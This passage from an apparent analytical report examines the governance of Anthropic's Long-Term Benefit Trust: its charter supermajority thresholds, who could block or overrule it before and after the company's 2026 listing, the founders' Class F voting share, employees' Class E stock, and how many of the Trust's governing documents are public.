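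The slow appointments are the best evidence that the trustees have been passive. Managers make most decisions at Anthropic, so outsiders could easily miss the trustees' influence. But only the trustees can elect the Trust's directors, and this is the one part of their job that outsiders can see. For most of the time since July 2024, they have left a seat empty or under someone else's control. They may work harder on the rest of their job, but there is no particular reason to assume so.

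A few facts would distinguish the three explanations. If the trustees are passive, the company's records should contain few requests for information and few questions about the safety reports they receive. If they agree with management, they could publish their reasons for supporting a controversial decision, such as the rewriting of the Responsible Scaling Policy. If they work in private, some drafts or release dates should have changed after they objected. Kreps could also help, because he spent two years on the board as the first director the Trust chose and must know whether the trustees ever tried to persuade him of anything.

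Some evidence will become public without anyone's permission. The trustees' choice for Kreps's seat, and how long they take to make it, will show whether they have become quicker and whether they now want someone who knows AI safety. A harder test would be a choice between safety and money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to check whether the authority to pause a model's release still holds after the company misses a revenue target. The trustees did not publicly have to make that choice in any of the 2026 cases.

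## Could stockholders change the Trust before Anthropic went public?

Yes, Anthropic itself said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust by using the failsafe provisions. How much this weakened the Trust depended on how large that majority had to be and who held the votes. Outside investors probably could not have reached the required majority without the co-founders, but the two groups together probably could have.

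### Why Anthropic left a way out

Anthropic wanted a body that nobody could bypass once the stakes were high, but it also saw the Trust as an experiment that might need correcting. Trustees elect their own successors, so if every change had needed their consent, a bad group of trustees could have stayed in control permanently.

A supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust alone. This was one of three ways to amend it that Anthropic's lawyers listed on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees could also agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, with the directors. The company expected the trustees to agree to most changes, and the failsafe provisions that let stockholders act alone were for cases where the trustees refused.

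Anthropic said the supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power, because by then the company would have learned more and the stakes would be higher. It gave no figures.

### Was the Trust "powerless"?

Stein-Perlman based his May 2024 argument on those missing figures. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he pointed out that even a supermajority can be easy to reach if a few investors own most of the stock. He thought Amazon and Google might own that much between them. If so, two companies with money at stake could supply much of the vote needed to remove the trustees' powers.

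One commenter on the post agreed with much of this but called "powerless" a "huge overstatement". The commenter argued that powers with legal and political limits are still powers, and that nobody calls the US president powerless because Congress can override a veto. The commenter would call the Trust powerless only if investors could stop it trivially, for instance with a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5% because Anthropic had already said that more than a simple majority was needed. Someone else said the chance that the Trust was powerless was probably more than 10%, but didn't say what would count as powerless.

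Others brought up OpenAI's board, which had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman but could not keep him out. The first commenter replied that the board might have succeeded in slightly different circumstances, and noted that prediction markets at the time often gave Altman less than a 50% chance of a quick return. But those odds show only that the traders were unsure, and the board may have been bound to lose for reasons the traders didn't know about.

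Ozzie Gooen raised a broader doubt in a reply to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He thought few boards are very effective and outsiders usually can't tell which ones are, so people should expect a structure like the Trust to be mediocre until they see good evidence that it isn't. When another commenter asked whether he meant bad design or bad practice, he said practice, so his doubt would remain even if the supermajority turned out to be very high.

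A more charitable possible explanation for the company's silence is that the terms made the Trust strong, and Anthropic did not want to remind investors of the chaos at OpenAI. But the company had sometimes boasted of the Trust's independence and said that some investors disliked it.

"Powerless" was too strong a word for a body that could elect directors, though the title qualified it with "maybe". Stein-Perlman was right that the answer depended on the figures, and he found some of them within a month.

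### What the charter required

In June 2024, Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from Delaware and published the relevant parts in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Any amendment to the sections on the Trust had to meet the charter's "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could meet it if three groups of them each approved the change separately, or if holders of a very large share of all the voting stock approved it in a single count.

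| Route | Whose approval | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three groups | Founders' voting common stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | Majority | At least 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| Single count | All voting stock except Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock. The Series A investors bought theirs in 2021, in Anthropic's first large funding round. They included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, so the separate Series A vote gave some early backers interested in safety a say over the Trust's future.

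The Trust could not vote its own stock against a change, because the charter left Class T out of the single count, along with all non-voting stock. The percentages applied to all the voting shares in existence, not just to the votes cast, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. That made the 85% threshold harder to reach than 85% of votes cast, since some holders of any widely owned stock never vote.

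The higher bar took effect one year after the "Final Phase-In Date", the charter's term for the day the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Accounts of this date differ, and *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) leaves out the eight-month wait that the charter required after Anthropic met its fundraising target.

The wait put the Final Phase-In Date in November 2024 and delayed the higher bar from around March 2025 to November 2025.

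Anthropic had said the supermajorities would increase "as the Trust's power phases in". In the charter, they stayed the same throughout the phase-in and rose once, a year after it ended. Stein-Perlman called the company's description "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter's thresholds, but said it might refer to the trust agreement instead.

From November 2024 to November 2025, the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board while the lower threshold still applied. The trustees elected only one director in that time, Reed Hastings. Nobody has produced evidence that the thresholds affected their timing. They completed their majority five months after the threshold rose, which could suggest that they were waiting for better protection, but they had also been slow before November 2024.

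### Who could have blocked a change?

Under an 85% rule, holders of just over 15% of the counted votes can block a change by refusing to support it, compared with just over 25% under the earlier 75% rule. The founders, the employees or a large investor could each have blocked a change if they held that much.

The seven co-founders came close even by a rough count. Fried and Reiter, using press estimates from February 2026, put each founder's stake at just under 2% of Anthropic. Each stake was worth about $7 billion when investors valued the company at $380 billion, so the seven together owned about 12.9%.

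That is a share of all the company's stock, but the charter counted only voting stock. By late 2025 it was publicly known that neither Amazon nor Google held voting shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares and 30 of them carry no votes. Only 70 count, and 85% of 70 is 59.5, so a change needs 60 shares in favour. Anyone with 11 voting shares, or 11% of the company, can block it.

Non-voting stock had to make up a little over 14% of Anthropic for the founders' 12.9% to exceed 15% of the counted votes, and it probably did. Amazon alone had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's later filings capped Amazon's stake at 12%, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have set such a cap if the stake had been tiny. Employees' unexercised stock options also carry no votes, which would have further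 increased the founders' share of the count.

But the founders' margin was thin. If one of the seven had sided with the investors, the other six would have owned about 11% of the company, and could have blocked a change alone only if non-voting stock made up more than 26% of Anthropic. Fried and Reiter also point out that each new funding round reduces the founders' percentage, and Anthropic's valuation had risen to $965 billion by late May 2026. Rijo found that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities as well as his own. If he already did so before the listing, that would have helped the founders slightly.

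The founders had much more control over the route through the three groups. From November 2025, that route required the support of 75% of the founders' own voting stock. If the seven held equal amounts, six of them were needed to reach 75%, because five had only 71%, so any two founders could block it.

The Series A investors could also block a change with slightly more than half of their shares. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists about 48.6 million Series A shares out of some 361 million preferred shares in December 2024, so around 24 million shares, less than 7% of the preferred stock, were enough. It is not known whether investors like Tallinn still held that many by 2026.

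Much less is known about the employees. Many of them held options or other awards that had not yet become stock, and the charter's use of the term "Voting Common Stock" suggests that some common stock carried no votes. Even if employees held 15% of the counted votes, thousands of people would have had to hold out separately. Their one advantage was that those who did nothing would have counted as opponents.

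Amazon and Google, though large investors, had no votes they could use to change or protect the Trust. This answers the most worrying version of Stein-Perlman's argument, that the two companies might have been able to change the Trust by themselves. The division of the remaining votes was less clear. Stein-Perlman tried to work it out in 2024 and gave up, partly because some shares from the 2023 funding round carried votes and others did not. He learned enough to say, in a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that he now tentatively thought the threshold was "super reasonable".

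His change of mind has received less attention than the original post. He changed his mind only about the charter, and he still wanted to know what the trust agreement allowed.

### No override in the charter

The charter as of March 2025 kept the same thresholds. Anthropic amended it again in September 2026, shortly before the listing. In that version, loops found no way for other stockholders to override the Trust or convert its Class T share without its consent.

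This was probably not a late concession to the Trust. In a footnote to his June 2024 post, Stein-Perlman had already read the older charter in much the same way, though he added that this reading "seems crazy" and suspected that he had misunderstood the document.

Delaware law makes this reading less strange than he thought. It gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights, and the Trust was the only holder of Class T. It also requires the board to propose an amendment before stockholders can vote on it.

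Any two directors could block an amendment that concerned the Trust, so the directors it had chosen could easily have stopped one. Three of them, Hastings, Narasimhan and Kreps, were on the board in April 2026, enough to block an amendment whoever the fourth was. Fried and Reiter counted Daniela Amodei as the fourth that month, which is evidence against the guess that the trustees chose Chris Liddell.

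The charter also protected the Trust's majority on the board. According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic could change the number of directors without the Trust's consent only by adding seats, and at least half of the new seats had to go to the Trust. Adding two seats to the seven would have given the Trust at least five of nine.

The charter's thresholds therefore look more like an extra condition than an override, because a change to the Trust's stock needed a supermajority of the other stockholders in addition to the Trust's agreement. But Anthropic had said that stockholders could act without the trustees, so loops thought the mechanism for doing so must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

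The charter protects the Class T share, but the trust agreement governs the trustees who vote it. If a supermajority of stockholders can amend that agreement, they may be able to replace the trustees or tell them how to vote. The trustees could then consent to converting the share, which would satisfy every protection in the charter.

The size of that supermajority is unknown, but the company's lawyers wrote in 2023 that the charter, the trust agreement and the other main contracts all used "a single, harmonized set of processes" for amendments that could seriously affect the Trust. If that was still true before the listing, the trust agreement had the same two routes as the charter, with the 85% figure and the separate votes by founders and investors. Fried and Reiter still called the supermajority "unspecified" in May 2026, nearly two years after Stein-Perlman published the charter's figures,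 but they may have been referring to the trust agreement.

This is good evidence but not proof, because the lawyers were summarizing a contract that Anthropic could have changed later without telling the public. If the trust agreement set a lower threshold than the charter, such as 67% of the votes, the founders' stake would not have been enough to protect the Trust, and Stein-Perlman's first fears would have been largely justified.

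### Could stockholders take the trustees to court?

The trust agreement also lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the Trust in court. This power is separate from the power to amend the agreement. The required amount of stock and holding period are private.

Stein-Perlman at first thought this sounded like "a straightforward way for Anthropic/stockholders to subvert the Trust", and in June 2024 he expected it to be the main source of their power over the trustees. He later reported that an independent person had told him it was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. He welcomed this explanation but had not verified it, and said he was still somewhat suspicious.

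What he was told fits the Trust's legal form. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue a careless trustee, so nobody can enforce the trustees' duties unless the agreement names someone to do it. Delaware's statute on purpose trusts allows this, and Anthropic's agreement names the company and its long-standing stockholders.

A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested the holding period was meant to keep out corporate raiders. Without it, an investor who thought safety was costing Anthropic money could buy a large stake, attack the trustees, and sell at a profit once the share price rose. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

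A court could order the trustees to do what the agreement already requires, but a stockholder could not use the lawsuit to lower the 85% threshold or abolish the Trust unless the agreement allowed this. The same commenters were unsure whether the agreement did.

Stockholders could still pressure the trustees by threatening to sue. The Trust's purpose includes stockholders' financial interests, so an investor could claim that the trustees had ignored those interests by electing directors who refused to release a profitable model. The claim would probably fail, because the Trust's purpose, as Fried and Reiter read it, lets trustees balance profit, mission and other interests however they wish. But trustees might want to avoid a lawsuit against one of the world's most valuable companies, even if they expected to win. Fried and Reiter consider the power to sue much less important than the power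 to end the Trust, and that seems right.

A bigger problem is that only the company and its stockholders are named as able to sue the trustees. If the trustees did nothing while Anthropic released a dangerous model, the company and its stockholders would have the least reason to take them to court. OpenAI's controlling foundation is a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California can step in if it neglects its mission. Anthropic chose a non-charitable trust, in which no public official has a comparable role. The right to enforce the Trust is therefore better suited to restraining trustees who do too much than to making passive trustees act.

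### Would investors have used their power?

Nobody has reported that stockholders ever used the failsafe provisions. Fried and Reiter, who call the provisions a "kill switch", would not take this as a sign that they didn't matter, because they expect the trustees' directors to hold back for fear of removal. The same mechanism worried Stein-Perlman, but Fried and Reiter approve of it.

Their reason is that they think OpenAI's board harmed both its investors and its mission in 2023. Fried told Fortune that the kill switch makes Anthropic's arrangement workable because the trustees can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far". He also admitted that no crisis had yet tested the idea (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

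Fried and Reiter do not think investors would remove the trustees if humanity were really in danger. They argue that most investors would not oppose the trustees in that case, and that those who did might fear public criticism or government action. They expect investors to use the power mainly against trustees who were being unreasonable.

This assumes that investors can tell the two cases apart. The most likely dispute at an AI company is about whether a danger is real. The trustees might believe that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, while investors see a few worrying test results and a competitor about to release something similar. The trustees would look unreasonable to those investors, so the Trust would be most at risk in the kind of case that Anthropic created it for.

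If the founders had agreed with the trustees, they could probably have blocked a revolt by investors. If the directors chosen by the trustees had dismissed Dario Amodei against the other founders' wishes, the founders and investors would have been on the same side, and on the charter's figures they might well have had the votes to change the Trust. Two founders who sided with the trustees could have blocked the route through the three groups. But they owned less than 4% of the company between them, so to block the single count they would have needed other stockholders, such as employees or early investors, to refuse as well.

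## Who can overrule the Trust now that Anthropic is a public company?

Anthropic's founders and employees can probably overrule the Trust if they act together, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1. Before the listing, the founders would have needed votes from outside investors to change the Trust against the trustees' wishes, but now they may need only employees' votes.

The listing also gave the founders a majority of the general vote, which settles most stockholder decisions. They can't use it to fill the Trust's four board seats, but they can use it to choose the other three directors by themselves.

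### How the founders got their votes

Weinberg and Pau reported that Anthropic planned to give its co-founders stock with extra votes, which none of its leaders had held before. Two people familiar with the matter told them the stock would help protect the founders from outside shareholder pressure. The founders needed the extra votes because they own so little ordinary stock. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei had only about 2% of the company. Few founder-CEOs in recent decades have taken a company public with so small a stake.

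In September 2026, Anthropic was asking its stockholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave its three founders a special class of stock, also called Class F, that can keep their share of the votes just under half, while Anthropic's founders got just over half.

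Reuters saw a copy of the filing and reported the details on September 28. Anthropic published the S-1 on October 26 and revised it on November 2. The final prospectus is dated November 18, and the shares, priced at $83, began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in the public offering and another $26 billion in a private sale to business partners, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

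### The five classes of stock

Two of Anthropic's five classes of stock, A and N, give their holders a share of the company's value, while the other three give only voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | General matters, with one vote a share and at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
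| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | The election and removal of most directors | None |

The public could buy only Class A stock in the offering. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ..." that goes to a vote.

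Anthropic's biggest partners hold Class N stock, which carries no vote on general matters. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, cited in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Both hold Class N, as do the seven companies that bought shares in the private sale: Google again, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic also put Class N shares worth about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund. The holders of at least a third of the company's stock therefore can't vote on general matters.

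Class N shares usually turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the market, the buyers would gain votes, and every other Class A holder's vote would count for a little less. The voting weight of the founders' Class F share would stay at 50.1%, however many Class A shares exist.

The Trust's Class T share kept its four board seats after the listing, but in a chart of the votes, Zinner notes that one of them needs "an additional approval" without naming who gives it. If the founders or the rest of the board do, they could limit the Trust to three of the seven directors by refusing. This may be one reason Anthropic wrote that the Trust "generally" elects and removes these directors.

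### How the Class F share works

The Founder LLC holds the Class F share on behalf of seven people. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Chris Olah and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic had also called a co-founder, is not among them. Dina (2026) asked the company about this for *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* and was told it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". The seven founders with a vote may therefore not include everyone who founded the company.

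A majority of the seven decides how to vote the share, so any four of them control 50.1% of the general vote. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report, contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. Dario Amodei can't control Anthropic alone, but he and his sister have two of the four votes they would need, and the others have worked with them for years. All seven left OpenAI in 2020, and some have known each other for more than a decade.

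If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder abstains and the other six split three to three on a shareholder proposal. If 60% of the Class A votes go against the proposal, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the proposal fails 60 to 40, as it would have without the Class F share.

If the founders deadlock, ordinary (Class A) stockholders decide. Seven founders voting yes or no can't deadlock unless someone abstains, but six can split three to three. Three founders who expected the Class A stockholders to agree with them could then refuse to compromise.

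The founders can give away nearly all their stock without losing control. Lichtenberg found that a co-founder who gave away 98% of their shares would still have a say over the Class F vote, and each co-founder has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. In most companies, a founder who gave away that much would lose votes as well as money.

The founders' 50.1% share of the general vote ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days, so five of them have to leave first. Until then, those who remain keep the full 50.1%. With three founders left, any two could direct a majority of the general vote at a company that investors valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed.

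Anthropic wrote that the seven would "initially" be the only members of the Founder LLC, which suggests that others could join later. New members would not extend the life of the share, because only the original seven count toward the test.

KSL reported that once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms. Only one group will come up for election each year. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, since a buyer has to win elections in more than one year to replace most of the board. Large American companies have mostly abandoned it, and investors tend to dislike it.

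The arrangement could also slow the Trust down. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove directors on a divided board only for cause unless the charter says otherwise. Without such an exception for the Trust, the trustees could not dismiss a director merely because they disagreed with her. Anthropic's charter probably includes one, since the company presents the power to remove directors as a basic feature of Class T.

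### An election with every public holder opposed

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats. Reuters reported in September that Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei would take two of them and Anthropic had not yet named anyone to the third.

Suppose the founders nominate someone for the third seat and every public holder objects. Out of every 1,000 votes in the general vote, the Class F share has 501 and all the Class A shares together have 499, so the founders' candidate wins even if every Class A share votes no.

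The real margin would be wider because the founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of it. Class N shares, which have no vote here, make up at least a third of the company, so the founders hold about 14% of the Class A shares, or about 70 of the 499 votes. With those votes, their candidate would win by about 571 to 429.

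The same count applies to shareholder proposals. If a pension fund asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, the founders could vote the proposal down even if every other outside investor supported it. Wise (2026) wrote in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no one will be able to outvote the seven founders, which is right for general matters as long as they agree among themselves.

The founders have most of the stockholder votes, but the Trust chooses most of the directors. Popular AI warns against adding these two powers up as if they were percentages of the same vote. The founders can't use their stockholder votes to fill the Trust's seats, and four of the seven founders can't win a board vote if the Trust's four directors all oppose them.

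### Which votes can change the Trust?

The founders would have full control if they could take away the Trust's seats. Without the Class T share, the general vote would presumably fill all seven seats, and the founders would win every one.

Mowshowitz writes in his top ten takeaways from the S-1 that the founders, "with the employees", can overrule the Trust. Employees vote through their Class E stock. Anthropic wrote on the cover of the S-1 that this stock votes "only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". Neither Mowshowitz's takeaway nor the cover states the required majority or whether the trustees must consent. Anthropic refers readers to the prospectus sections on governance and capital stock for the details, so what follows is an outline of the rule, not its exact wording.

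The simplest rule that fits these descriptions is that a change to the Trust would go through if both the founders, voting the Class F share, and the employees, voting their Class E stock, approved it. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E stock, whose holders vote on almost nothing, and why the co-founders can't hold it, since they would otherwise vote in both groups.

The rule probably doesn't require the trustees' consent. If it did, no one could use it to overrule them, and Anthropic has said since 2023 that the failsafe provisions exist for cases where the trustees refuse. But Mowshowitz may have been summarizing loosely, and the rule could let founders and employees force some changes on the Trust while still requiring the trustees' consent for others.

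The founders and employees would need more than a simple charter amendment to overrule the Trust, because the Trust's directors can normally block one at the board and the Trust has its own vote on changes that would harm its share.

One possible route is through the charter itself, which can provide that a share converts or loses its powers when certain other stockholders vote for this. Carrying out such a term does not amend the charter, so the board and the Trust would not have to approve it. The charter from before the listing had no such term that worked without the Trust's consent, but loops expected Anthropic to replace that charter just before the offering closed.

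The other way to overrule the Trust is through the trust agreement, as was probably the case before the listing. If the founders and employees can now change that agreement, they may be able to replace the trustees with people willing to give up the Class T share.

A merger is a third, weaker possibility. Delaware courts have allowed mergers to change the rights of a class of stock without that class's separate vote, unless the charter requires such a vote. But the board has to approve a merger first, so the Trust's directors would have a chance to block it.

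KSL reported that Anthropic had planned for the possibility that the Class T stock would go away, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but those provisions don't protect how the directors are chosen.

### How hard would it be?

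The missing percentage determines how many employees it would take to stop the founders from abolishing the Trust. Suppose every employee has an equal number of Class E votes. If a simple majority is enough, the founders would need the support of just over half the staff. If the rule requires 85%, about one employee in seven could block them by refusing.

The founders' side of the vote may have become easier to win. Under the old charter, one route to changing the Trust required 75% of the founders' own voting stock, which meant about six of the seven founders. Now a majority of the founders normally decides how the Class F share is voted. If that also applies to changes to the Trust, four founders can carry their side of the vote even if the other three object.

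It is also possible that Anthropic kept a rule based on a very large share of the general vote, with Class E as an extra condition or an alternative. If the threshold were still 85%, the founders would start with 50.1% from Class F and need another 34.9 points from Class A, or about 70% of all Class A votes. They hold about 14% of the Class A votes themselves, so they would have to win nearly two-thirds of the rest. That would be difficult, and public investors would have a real say in the outcome.

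Whatever the exact threshold is, the founders can almost certainly block an attempt by outside investors to overrule the Trust. Class A can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote, so it can't reach 75%, 85% or even a bare majority unless the Class F share votes with it. It is uncertain how much help the founders would need to overrule the Trust themselves.

The rule might also change when the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone. Ordinary stockholders would then elect three directors and the Trust would elect four, and no single owner would be strong enough to compete with it. But someone would still need the power to correct a bad group of trustees, which is why Anthropic originally created the failsafe provisions. If the rule always requires the Class F share, nobody could overrule the Trust after that share disappears. If employees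 or Class A holders take over the founders' role, the Trust might be less secure than Mowshowitz expects.

### Did the trustees agree to the change?

Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve the founders' new votes, and the board must have approved them too. The board had six directors at the time, three of them chosen by the Trust. Assuming the board's 75% rule was still in force, any two directors could have blocked the change if it had affected the parts of the charter on the Trust. The Trust's directors therefore probably supported the change, or at least chose not to oppose it.

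It is less clear whether the trustees voted on the change. They would have had a separate vote if it harmed the special rights of the Class T share. Anthropic could argue that the Class F share doesn't harm those rights, because it has no vote on the Trust's seats. That argument is reasonable for the 50.1% alone, but much weaker if the same package gave the founders and employees a new way to overrule the Trust. In that case, the trustees should have had a vote and may have approved the change.

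The founders had few people to negotiate with. Cuéllar had left in August for his job at Anthropic, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, did not join the Trust until October. In September, while the company was seeking its stockholders' approval, Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke were the only trustees, and one of the Trust's board seats was still empty. The Trust was therefore at its weakest while Anthropic was settling the balance of power for the coming decades, though this does not mean the founders took advantage of the gaps.

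The trustees may have had good reasons to agree. Anthropic was about to go public, and if they trusted the founders more than hedge funds, they could have seen the Class F share as protection. They could also have asked for the employees' vote as a condition of agreeing. A short public statement from them would settle why they agreed.

### Does founder control protect the Trust or weaken it?

The best argument that the Class F share protects the Trust is that a listed company, unlike a private one, can't choose its investors. A fund that thought safety testing was costing Anthropic too much could buy shares and look for allies among other investors. With ordinary voting rights, it might in time have won the three general seats, and perhaps enough votes to change the Trust. As long as the Class F share exists, the fund has no realistic chance of doing either.

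In May, Fried and Reiter argued for the failsafe provisions because investors could use them to restrain unreasonable trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, investors have lost that power, and the trustees can make decisions that cost investors a lot of money as long as the founders or the employees support them. Fortune's earlier headline about a safety mission that Wall Street can veto would then be out of date, as would Stein-Perlman's original fear that big investors might control the Trust.

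The argument that it weakens the Trust is that the people the trustees are supposed to check could help overrule them. Dario and Daniela Amodei run the company, and the other founders have worked closely with them for years. The trustees' most important power is to elect directors who could dismiss the chief executive or refuse to release a model. If four founders and enough employees can take that power away, the people the Trust was meant to restrain have most of the support they need to remove that restraint.

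The founders would previously have needed investors' votes to weaken the Trust. Investors were unlikely protectors of a safety body, but they did not work for Anthropic, so the founders would have had to explain their reasons to outsiders, some of whom might have refused or talked to the press. Now the founders may only have to convince people inside the company.

Those employees won't necessarily side with the founders. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they know far more about its models than any investor. If the founders wanted to abolish the Trust in order to release a model that the safety staff thought dangerous, they might well lose the employees' vote. Class E could therefore be the trustees' best protection.

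But employees also have reasons to side with management. Managers decide who is hired, promoted and dismissed, and therefore who gets to vote. Most employees own stock or hope to, so a decision that delays a profitable model also costs them money. A vote would most likely follow a dispute over the chief executive rather than a careful debate about one model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that employees and investors together forced OpenAI's board to take Sam Altman back within four days. Anthropic's employees might be able to do the same by a lawful vote.

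Much would depend on details such as whether employees vote in secret, whether they keep their Class E stock after they leave, and how long the trustees have to make their case before a vote. Employees would probably find it harder to oppose Dario Amodei in an open vote than in a secret one.

The listing has therefore made the Trust stronger against investors but probably weaker against the founders. The loss of power over the founders matters more to critics who see the Trust as a check on Anthropic itself. As long as the founders and trustees agree about the risks, investors can't do much to either group. If the founders change their minds, the trustees will depend on the employees.

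### What investors, scholars and the press made of it

Anthropic's stock closed at $88.91 on its second day of trading, about 7% above the offer price. That is weak evidence of what investors think of the Trust, since people who expect Anthropic to grow very fast may accept terms they dislike.

Large investors have fought unequal voting rights for years, Lichtenberg reported, but with little success at the technology companies they most want to own. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

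These figures should reassure some of Anthropic's investors, but they don't show that founder control causes good returns. Founders can demand extra votes only when their company is so promising that investors are very eager to buy in. The figures also measure only financial returns, and the Trust exists because profit and the public interest can conflict.

Reuters was more worried. The Jerusalem Post's version of its September report quoted Anthropic's warning to investors that the company's structure could lead to decisions that hurt the value of their stock. It also gave examples of chief executives who had hurt their companies by ignoring investors. Meta, for example, agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the problem at its annual meetings.

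In the Meta example, activist investors asked for more safety, and the chief executive's extra votes helped him refuse. This counts against the usual defence of founder control, which assumes that investors want profit and founders protect the mission. Investors who think Anthropic is being reckless will have no more power over its founders than those who think it is too careful.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the purpose of Anthropic's legal form. He told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh factors other than price. The Trust's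 directors could also reject a merger with such a buyer, and the founders could vote it down.

Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) does not think this legal form is enough, and argued in an opinion piece for Fortune that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Other experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. This leeway matters more under founder control, because outside stockholders can't vote out the directors who use it.

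Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". The founders have already passed some tests of this kind, such as their dispute with the Pentagon. The Class F share lets them keep pursuing the public benefit whatever their investors think, but it doesn't address the critics' original question of what would happen if the founders themselves no longer wanted to.

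## How much of the Trust's rules and work can outsiders see?

When Bernanke joined the Trust in July 2026, the public could read only one of the four main documents behind its powers, the charter. Anthropic published at least two of the others, including the trust agreement, with its S-1 on October 26. Outsiders can now check most of the rules, but they still see very little of the trustees' work: how often they meet, what they advise, how they vote and why they choose the people they do.

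### The four documents

| Document | Public in July 2026? | What outsiders could not tell without it | In the S-1 exhibits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | Yes, for a fee or from critics' copies | (Text available) | Yes |
| Trust agreement | No | How large a majority could change the Trust, and what exactly the trustees must do | Yes |
| Investors' rights agreement | No | Which board decisions could need more than a simple majority | Yes |
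| Voting agreement | No | Whether the Trust had promised to choose certain directors | Apparently not |

Delaware sells copies of a company's charter to anyone who asks. Stein-Perlman collected nearly every version of Anthropic's in an online folder. Drake Thomas, who writes on LessWrong, paid $60 for the March 2025 version. When someone asked the blogger Willison (2026) whether Anthropic had anything like OpenAI's yearly tax filings, which include a mission statement, he explained that public benefit corporations, unlike nonprofits, don't have to file these. He then asked Claude, which found Stein-Perlman's folder.

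Outsiders could have the charter's text and still not fully understand it. Thomas noticed a clause that could require 61% of the directors to approve some board decisions. Stein-Perlman had missed it, although he had been collecting charters for more than a year. He said he had not compared the versions carefully and that, as far as he knew, the only lawyers who had read the charter worked for Anthropic or advised it.

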